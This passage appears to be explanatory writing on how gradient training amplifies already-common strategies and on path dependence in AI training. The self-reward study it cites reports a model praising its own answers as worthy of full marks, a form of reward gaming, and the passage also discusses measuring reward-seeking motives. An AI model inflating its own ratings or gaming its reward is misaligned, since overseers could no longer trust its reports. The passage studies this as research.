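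dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the strategy's current probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Of two equally rewarded strategies, the more common one therefore gains faster.

Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of using strategy A, 10% of using B and 60% of using C, and that A and B always succeed while C always fails. By the time gradient training has reduced C to 1%, A has reached about 95% and B only 4%, so A's lead over B has grown from threefold to 24-fold even though both earn the same reward. In a large population of asexual organisms with the same starting proportions, selection against C would leave A three times as common as B, at about 74% and 25%. Real networks share weights between strategies, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of gradient training.

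Pretraining influences where reinforcement learning starts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining data affects how aligned a model is, and that later training weakens this effect but does not remove it.

Chance can also lead training runs to produce different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a two-billion-weight model 60 times, using the same prompts in the same order. The model rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9, and the rating served as the reward. Some of the trained models claimed to have feelings, others expressed love for the universe, and one praised its own answers as worthy of full marks.

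This shows strong path dependence, but the setting encourages it because each model set its own reward. An early quirk could change later ratings and so reinforce itself. With a fixed grader, the runs might have ended up much more alike. Zhong also calls the work a toy project. A better test would repeat Højmark and colleagues' measurement on many runs with the same grader and starting model. If the runs earned similar rewards but differed widely in reward-seeking, the reward alone could not explain which motives they acquired.
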